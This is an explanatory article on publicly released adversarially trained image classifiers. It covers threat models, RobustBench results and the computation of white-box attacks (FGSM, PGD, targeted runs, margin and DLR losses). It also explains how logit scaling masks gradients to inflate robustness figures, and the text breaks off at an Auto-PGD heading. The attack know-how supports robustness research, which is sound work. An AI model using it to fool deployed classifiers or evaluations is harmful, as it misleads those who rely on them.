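# How Publicly Released Adversarially Trained Models Hold Up Against New Attacks

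## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. Usually it is a photograph whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice, but enough that an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) gives it a different label. In adversarial training, the standard defence, the developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the attacked inputs, computing new ones as the model changes.

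Many research groups have published models trained in this way, first image classifiers and later language models. They release a checkpoint, a file of the trained weights that determine the model's behavior, usually with a stated level of robustness. Other researchers then download the file and try to break the model. A successful attack can show that robustness is a point or two below the stated figure, or that it is close to zero, in which case the claim collapses. Sometimes an attack succeeds with a kind of change that the developers never claimed the model could resist, which does not contradict their claim.

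### Origins

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. For every image they tried, this produced an adversarial example nearly indistinguishable from the original. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, where the full range of a pixel is 1.

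Random noise has a much weaker effect. A classifier still identified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of the altered images fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data.

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples using only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may move each of n input values by at most ε, and the weights have average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε × m × n. Each change stays tiny, but the shift grows with the number of values, and images have thousands.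 Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

The argument led to an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and FGSM moves every value by ε in that direction, once. Because it takes a single step, the attack was fast enough for Goodfellow and colleagues to recompute it throughout training and train on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, this reduced their network's error rate against FGSM, the same attack used in training, from 89.4% to 17.9%.

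### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) add the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and it means nothing until someone says how to measure the change. Four measures, or norms, are common:

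- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed at all.

Digital photographs usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all of these values at once, each by up to 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values.

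An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, permits a different set of changes. The attacker could use all of it to move one colour value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two steps. So a model that resists every change within the ℓ∞ budget may still fail on changes within the ℓ2 budget.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses perturbation budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The field settled on budgets small enough that the correct label should stay the same. *RobustBench* describes resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker outside the laboratory has no reason to stay within a norm bound.

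Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works without them. Dong and colleagues divide black-box attacks into those that use the model's output probabilities, those that use only its final label, and those that are developed on a substitute model in the hope that they will also fool the original.

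### Measuring accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a given attack within the budget.

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Ideally, one would count the inputs for which no allowed change produces an error, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. An adversarial example may exist even where the attack fails, so this count gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates it. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) warn that attacks that stop short of the worst case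 can give "a false sense of security".

### The training objective

The modern form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for a change to the input, S for the set of changes the threat model allows, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Ordinary training is the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

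In each training step on CIFAR-10, the training program draws a batch of images and moves each one to a random point within the budget of 8. It then runs seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative version of FGSM, while keeping the weights fixed. Each PGD step moves every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that is more than 8 from the original. Next, the program holds the altered images fixed and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent to lower the loss on those images with their correct labels. Because this changes the weights slightly, the program has to start the attack afresh for the next batch. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so the whole procedure takes roughly eight times the computation of normal training.

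Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class. The researchers therefore made the layers of their CIFAR-10 network ten times wider.

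### Why the result is an empirical claim

If training drove the loss in this objective almost to zero and the inner maximum were exact, no allowed change could fool the model on the training data. This is the basis for the phrase "a concrete security guarantee" in the paper's abstract, but PGD only approximates the inner maximum.

Madry et al. had evidence that PGD comes close to finding the worst-case input. For five images from each dataset, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated and much worse points might exist where gradient methods rarely reach. Danskin's theorem justifies updating the weights at the worst-case input, but its conditions do not hold for these networks, so they relied on seeing the loss fall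 steadily during training. They had shown only that the model withstood the attacks they tried.

Certified robustness means having a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given input. Certification gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy, often a very pessimistic one, while attacks give an upper bound.

The paper's own figures show how much robust accuracy depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. On MNIST, the perturbation budget was 0.3 of the full pixel range, but the digits stay readable at this size of change because they are nearly pure black and white. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.8%, and robust accuracy fell from 93.2% under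 one 40-step run of PGD to 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random restarts.

### The public challenges

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone check its reported robustness, but it also lets any attacker compute its gradients. The release took place in stages through two public contests, whose results show the effect of each stage.

In the *MNIST challenge* (2017) and the *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), the organisers first published the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret. They also posted a cryptographic fingerprint of each weights file so that anyone could later confirm that the released file was the one contestants had attacked. Contestants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, each changed within the budget, and the organisers ranked each attack by the secret model's accuracy on these images. After some months, the organisers released the weights and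 opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks.

| Best attack on the leaderboard | MNIST (ε = 0.3) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| While the weights were secret | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| When the white-box board opened (late 2017) | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| MultiTargeted, by Gowal and colleagues (2019) | 88.36% | 44.03% |

The largest drop, more than 16 points on CIFAR-10, came with the release itself. The attack that opened the white-box board was plain 20-step PGD, with no new idea in it. Nothing about the model had changed, only what the attacker knew. (The 47.04% is slightly better than the 45.8% that the paper gives for the same number of steps, presumably because the challenge file came from a separate training run. A figure belongs to a checkpoint, and another run of the same method will give a somewhat different one.)

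Keeping the weights secret had protected the model only from attackers who could not query it freely. After the release, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) attacked the same models using only their outputs. This reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10, with successful attacks taking an average of 233 and 569 queries, respectively. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was nearly the same as under PGD, which had full access to the weights.

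Attacks improved slowly after the weights were made public. The best MNIST entry, from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%, and the organisers stopped taking submissions in May 2022. Nearly four years of white-box attacks had found errors on a further 162 of the 10,000 test images. Much of that loss required no new kind of attack, since Gowal and colleagues reduced the MNIST model's accuracy to 88.21% just by tuning ordinary PGD. *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) proposed a better way to choose starting points, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 44.32%, compared with 46.03% for PGD from ordinary random starts. These stronger attacks caused only small losses in accuracy, and the original claims largely held.

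It is less clear how far that result extends to other models. Researchers came to routinely test new attacks on these two checkpoints, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks have overfitted to them. They also think one or two models per dataset are too few to test an attack properly, which is partly why they assembled a public collection of more than 80 models.

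## What is claimed for the released image classifiers

The easiest place to get a robust image classifier is the Model Zoo, a collection of checkpoints that Croce and colleagues maintain alongside the RobustBench leaderboard. By May 2026 it offered 75 robust models for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 29 for ImageNet under 4/255. Each has an identifier, such as Carmon2019Unlabeled, and can be downloaded and loaded with two lines of Python. The leaderboard lists more models, including 98 for CIFAR-10 under the same budget, because some developers did not want their files in the collection and the organisers have not yet added others.

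To enter the leaderboard, developers must describe their method in a public paper and give the checkpoint to the organisers, Croce and colleagues, though they need not publish the checkpoint. The organisers exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image, because standard attacks often fail on such models even when they are not robust. They test the rest themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test, so the leaderboard figures can differ from the developers' own. For example, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% robust accuracy for a 2020 model, but the organisers measured 53.42%.

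Two older collections come from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT. The *robustness* library (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) is a Python package for adversarial training, released with checkpoints of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) holds the ImageNet models that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). The file names give the norm and budget used in training. One file contains a wide ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. Another contains a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01. That network comes with almost no claim of robustness, even though it is adversarially trained, because the budget would let an attacker change a single colour value by less than three steps out of 255.

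Newer ImageNet models mostly use other architectures. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) compared ConvNeXts, which are modernised convolutional networks, with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. A standard vision transformer converts each patch into a list of numbers in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced that step with a few convolutional layers, called a "ConvStem", and this small change made the models a good deal more robust.

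The strongest downloadable ImageNet models are missing from the Model Zoo. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method they call AdvXL to train a transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion web images. The weights are in the paper's code repository, UCSC-VLAA (2024).

### The leading models

The table gives the clean and robust accuracy of representative models. The AdvXL figures come from its developers, and the rest come from RobustBench.

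| Model | Architecture | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255** | | | | |
| Mądry et al. (2017) | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| *robustness* library (2019) | ResNet-50 | none | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| Carmon et al. (2019) | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Wang, Pang et al. (2023) | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
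| Bartoldson et al. (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| **ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255** | | | | |
| *robustness* library (2019) | ResNet-50 | none | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| Salman et al. (2020) | WideResNet-50-2 | none | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| Singh et al. (2023) | ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | none | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| Liu et al. (2023) | Swin-L | none | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MIMIR (Xu et al., 2023) | Swin-L | none | 78.62% | 59.68% |
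| AdvXL (2024) | ViT-g/14 | about 1 billion from the web | 83.9% | 71.0% |

On 2 April 2026, the model by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 list on RobustBench, and the model by Mądry et al. stood 79th. The older model's robust accuracy of 44.04% is almost the same as the 44.03% it had kept under the MultiTargeted attack in the public challenge.

The leaderboard is out of date. In July 2026 its newest model was from 2024, as Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench*. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher CIFAR-10 result for a transformer that the leaderboard does not include, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

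The leaderboard also lists a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack for MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is why Bunzel names a different model as the most robust. MeanSparse is a component that developers add to a model after training, in this case to the Bartoldson checkpoint. An attack adapted to the component reduced robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original checkpoint's 73.71%, so the component has no demonstrated benefit here. RobustBench has separate columns for accuracy under AutoAttack and for the lowest robust accuracy known from any attack, and it ranks models by the latter.

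On ImageNet, MIMIR leads the Model Zoo's table by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 images the organisers use, and the second-place model has higher clean accuracy. AdvXL scores more than 11 points higher than both on the same test. ImageNet scores are not comparable with CIFAR-10 scores, because the ImageNet attack budget is half as large and the model chooses among 1,000 classes instead of ten.

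### Why newer models score higher

The training method has changed less than one might expect from the scores. When Croce and colleagues reviewed their leaderboards in 2021, the best entries still used variants of PGD adversarial training. Much of the later improvement on CIFAR-10 came with more training images and larger networks.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added similar unlabelled photographs, used an ordinary classifier to guess their labels, and trained the robust model on all the images. The leaderboard allows a fairly direct measure of how much such data helps, because for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra photographs.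 With them, robust accuracy was 65.87% rather than 57.14%, and clean accuracy was about six points higher.

From 2021, developers began to use synthetic images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many small steps. A WideResNet-70-16 reached 64.20% with a million such images and, in another paper by the same researchers, 66.10% with 100 million. Wang, Pang and colleagues then used a better generator and reached 70.69% with only 50 million (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023). These projects differed in other ways too, but the last result suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity.

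Wu and colleagues trained a small transformer on different proportions of real and generated images and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images alone, 73.6% with generated images alone, and 73.8% with the best mixture, which was nine parts generated to one part real. Transformers overfit small datasets badly, so the gain from generated images is probably larger here than it would be for a convolutional network.

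RobustBench's "extra data" column lists the Bartoldson model as having none, even though it was trained on 300 million synthetic images. This is presumably because the image generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. A reader who filters the leaderboard for models without extra data will still be comparing models trained on very different numbers of images.

As for size, the two numbers in a name like WideResNet-28-10 give the number of layers and how many times wider they are than in the basic design. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) produced four networks of different sizes, each with a million synthetic images:

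| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 88.50% | 64.58% |

Going from the second network to the third, which means going from 36 million parameters to 267 million, added about 3.5 points. The extra 36 layers of the largest network added 0.4. The Bartoldson model, the current leader, combined a large network with many more images, and according to Wu and colleagues it also trained for 10,000 epochs, five times as long as the 2023 model. (An epoch is as many training examples as the original dataset contains.)

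ImageNet already has over a million training images, and 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel examined use no additional data. Robust accuracy depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture. Swin-B, a mid-sized transformer, appears four times in the Model Zoo's ImageNet table, with robust accuracies ranging from 38.30%, for a model from a 2022 paper, to 56.16%, for one that Liu and colleagues published a year later. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes how the recipes differed among the four released models it uses. The ResNet-101 had a fairly short training schedule, while the two transformers and the ConvNeXt trained for 300 epochs with a different optimiser and stronger augmentation (random crops, colour shifts and similar changes to the training images).

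AdvXL added data, and its developers had to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training so that they could use a billion images. They ran most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then finished with a short phase on full-size images with stronger attacks. In a trial on a smaller transformer, Wang and colleagues found that halving the width and height of the images in the long first phase saved 75% of the computation and lowered robust accuracy against 20-step PGD by 2.0 points. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the model learned to match each attacked image to its caption.

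### How to read a claim

The Bartoldson model's clean accuracy of 93.68% means that it misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with no attack. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% means that attacks within the budget cause errors on 1,997 more, leaving 7,371 classified correctly.

The stated result thus already includes successful attacks. A good attack on this checkpoint should work on about one in five of the images that the model initially classifies correctly. For the model by Mądry et al., it should work on about half, since that model misclassifies 1,286 images without an attack and another 4,310 when attacked. Finding even a few hundred adversarial examples against either model does not contradict anything its developers said.

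In the Model Zoo's tutorial, Croce and colleagues attack the Carmon model, which has a stated robust accuracy of 59.53%, on 50 test images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before the attack. The first attack in AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for 19 of those, and a second attack finds one more, all within 17 seconds. This leaves a robust accuracy of 52% on the sample. With only 50 images, the difference of about 7.5 points from the full test set could easily be due to chance.

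To lower the leader's figure, a new attack has to stay within the budget of 8/255 and cause errors on some of the 7,371 remaining images. Every 100 new errors lower the result by one percentage point. An attack that brought the model down to 72% would be a real improvement on existing attacks, but the claim would still largely hold. If the model classified only a few hundred images correctly under attack, the claim would be refuted. An attack that changes colour values by up to 16 steps, or that pastes a sticker onto the picture, could fool the model on every image without affecting the claim, though it might matter a great deal to someone who planned to use the model.

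The figure also describes the test set as a whole and guarantees nothing about any single image. One network near the bottom of the RobustBench list, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020), does offer a guarantee. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so only 40 of 10,000 images are neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. However, its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of an ordinary classifier.

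### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models without certification also lose clean accuracy, but papers seldom report how much. They usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models rather than with the same network after ordinary training. Bunzel set out to compare 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards with their ordinarily trained counterparts.

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models depends considerably on which models are compared. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's data has an accuracy of 99.50%, and the robust models under the ℓ∞ budget average 12.0 percentage points lower. Part of that gap arises because the best ordinary classifiers use different architectures, so it is more useful to compare each robust model with an ordinary model of the same architecture.

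For about half of the models, nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a "proxy", a related architecture with a known accuracy. For WideResNet-70-16, for example, the proxy is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. The table shows the mean gap in percentage points with proxies included and with exact matches only, and the number of models behind each mean. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

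| Leaderboard | Including proxies | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −7.6 (96 models) | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | −3.5 (20 models) | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −17.5 (38 models) | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −8.5 (30 models) | −8.5 (30 models) |

The two columns differ partly because of the proxies and partly because they cover different sets of models. The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain because it is based on only ten exact matches.

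Even comparisons between models with the same architecture probably understate how much accuracy recent models lose on ordinary images through adversarial training. Where there was a choice, the ImageNet accuracies for ordinary networks come from each architecture's original training recipe, though later recipes work better. Many of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models used millions of synthetic images that the ordinary networks in the comparison did not have. An ordinary network trained on the same images for as long might well exceed its published accuracy.

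The averages also include many old models. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. On ImageNet it rose from 62.6% to 77.4%. Some developers recover more clean accuracy by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this on ImageNet and reaches 81.48% clean accuracy and 58.50% robust accuracy. Compared with the Swin-L models, its clean accuracy is between two and three points higher and its robust accuracy is about a point lower.

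Users of these models give up more than clean accuracy. In another test from the Model Zoo's documentation, Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary classifier got 74.4% of them right, and the Carmon model only 31.1%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training improves average accuracy across the full set of such corruptions. Croce and colleagues also found that most ℓ∞ models are underconfident, meaning that they assign their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy warrants. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards corrects much, but not all, of this.

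### Image encoders for vision-language models

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, usually receives the picture through an image encoder. Many use CLIP, a pair of networks trained so that a photograph and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. An attacker who can alter the numbers for a picture can influence everything the language model does with the picture, so several groups have adversarially trained the encoder.

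TeCoA, from *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023), fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images so that each one still matches a caption naming its correct class. Its developers want this robustness to carry over to datasets not used in fine-tuning. FARE, from *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024), needs no labels and trains the encoder to produce nearly the same numbers for an attacked image as the original CLIP produced for the clean one. The new encoder can then replace the original in an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. More recent work cited in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) includes Sim-CLIP, which also needs no labels, and a paper arguing that CLIP's text encoder needs to be robust too. RobustBench ranks only classifiers, so these encoders have no leaderboard score comparable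 to the ones above.

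## How an attack is computed when the weights are public

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute how a slight change to each pixel value would change the model's output. White-box attacks rely on this calculation, which is easiest to follow on a classifier with only three inputs.

### A linear classifier

Suppose a classifier multiplies its three inputs by the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), adds up the results and then adds b = −0.7. It answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. For the input x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), the score is

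1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5

and the answer is "yes". An attacker who wants a "no" has to take more than 0.5 off the score.

An ℓ∞ budget allows all three inputs to change at once, each by up to ε. Lowering the first input by ε reduces the score by 2ε, raising the second reduces it by ε, and lowering the third reduces it by 0.5ε, for a total of 3.5ε. With ε = 0.1, the score falls by 0.35 to 0.15, and the attack fails. No other change within this budget could succeed, because every input has already moved as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the score. With ε = 0.15, the score falls by 0.525 to −0.025, and the answer becomes "no". The score reaches zero at ε = 0.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.143, so any larger budget is enough.

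The best change differs under the other norms. The ℓ1 norm counts a unit of change equally on any input, so the best change lowers only the first input, which has the largest weight, by 0.25. The ℓ2 norm adds up squares, so one large change increases it more than several small ones with the same total. The smallest change under ℓ2 therefore moves every input in proportion to its weight. The table shows the smallest change for each norm and its size in all three.

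| Norm to minimise | Change to the three inputs | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −0.143, +0.143, −0.143 | **0.143** | 0.247 | 0.429 |
| ℓ2 | −0.190, +0.095, −0.048 | 0.190 | **0.218** | 0.333 |
| ℓ1 | −0.250, 0, 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | **0.250** |

In each case, the smallest change equals the score divided by the size of the weights, measured in the dual of the norm used for the change. This is the ℓ1 norm of w (3.5) for an ℓ∞ change, the ℓ2 norm (2.29) for an ℓ2 change, and the ℓ∞ norm (2) for an ℓ1 change. If a classifier had 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, and all its weights were of the same size, the smallest ℓ∞ change would be 3,072 times smaller than for a classifier with one such weight and the same score. The smallest ℓ2 change would be about 55 times smaller, and the smallest ℓ1 change would be the same.

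Real inputs also have a valid range, here 0 to 1. An attacker who could change only the third input would have to lower it by 1.0, which is impossible because it starts at 0.4.

For a linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst-case change within an ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with a budget of 0.25 to a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

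### From one step to many

A neural network computes one score for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. A forward pass through the network gives the logits and the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and this gradient takes the place of the weights w. The one-step attack is

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

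where, as before, L is the loss, θ the model's weights and y the correct label.

The gradient describes the network only near the input where it was computed. Many networks are made of a very large number of linear pieces, and the gradient is exact only within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version did not lie on the same piece, contrary to what the linear explanation of adversarial examples assumes. The network was also significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. A single large step can therefore be a poor guess, even though it often fools an undefended model.

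Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the allowed changes. In the ℓ∞ case, the projection keeps each colour value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. In the ℓ2 case, the program steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. If the total change is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε.

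### Step size, number of steps and starting points

Steps that are too small leave the image near its starting point, and steps that are too large jump over the places where the loss is highest. The right size differs from model to model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps on four adversarially trained models, with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, and with every step size it levelled off below what a better method could reach. An attack with 1,000 steps is therefore not necessarily much stronger than one with 50.

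Another way to spend computation is to start again from a different random point within the budget. The attack counts as successful if any of the runs finds an adversarial example. The measurements that Mądry and colleagues made on their MNIST model allow a comparison of the two:

| Steps | Runs | Forward and backward passes per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 91.8% |
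| 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 89.3% |

Both the extra steps and the extra runs strengthened the attack, but the extra steps took much less computation. They lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with 120 more passes, while the extra runs lowered it by 2.8 points with 1,520 more.

Separate PGD runs find different adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found that the end points lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, in directions nearly at right angles to one another. But PGD reaches a similar loss from almost any start, so restarts usually cause errors on only a few more images.

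Targeted runs often work better than untargeted ones for the same amount of computation. An untargeted attack pushes the image towards whichever wrong class currently seems easiest to reach, and can spend all its steps on a class it never reaches. A targeted run pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and the program repeats this for each of the others. If the aim is only to cause an error, any wrong answer counts as a success, even if it isn't the target class. The MultiTargeted attack from the public challenges uses the same idea.

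Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs with nine targeted ones, enough to try every wrong class in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models. The CIFAR-10 model by Mądry et al. had a robust accuracy of 44.28% under the targeted runs and 46.03% under the untargeted ones. For the ResNet-50 from the *robustness* library, the figures were 49.32% and 52.65%. For a few other defences, the targeted result was more than ten points lower. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did slightly better.

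### The loss

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, the same loss that developers use for training. It is the negative logarithm of p_y, the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If z_i is the logit of class i and p_i its probability, the gradient is

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is multiplied by a tiny number.

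ℓ∞ attacks use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient doesn't hinder them unless its values are too small for the computer to represent. The computer then stores those values as zero, which has no sign, and the attack stops changing the image.

A developer can cause this without making the model any more robust. For example, suppose a model with three classes outputs logits of 9, 7 and 4 for an image, and the first class is correct. The model gives that class a probability of 88%. If the developer multiplies all logits by 100, the model's prediction for every image stays the same, but the probability of the second class in this example falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. This rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers that networks usually use, which go down to only about 10⁻⁴⁵.

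The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, avoids the probabilities and compares logits directly:

margin loss = max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

It is positive exactly when the model makes an error. However, it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle cause numerical trouble here too. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits and called the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

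DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits, regardless of class. Rescaling the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels.

| Loss | Logits 9, 7, 4 | Logits 900, 700, 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.133 | 0 |
| Margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues that had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, because almost all entries of the loss gradient were zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective, and targeted runs with the DLR loss reduced robust accuracy to 41.16%, about two percentage points below the 43.17% that the model's developers had reported.

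The choice of loss matters less on models with ordinary logits. The checkpoint by Mądry et al. has 44.75% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack and 44.28% under the targeted DLR attack.

### Auto-PGD

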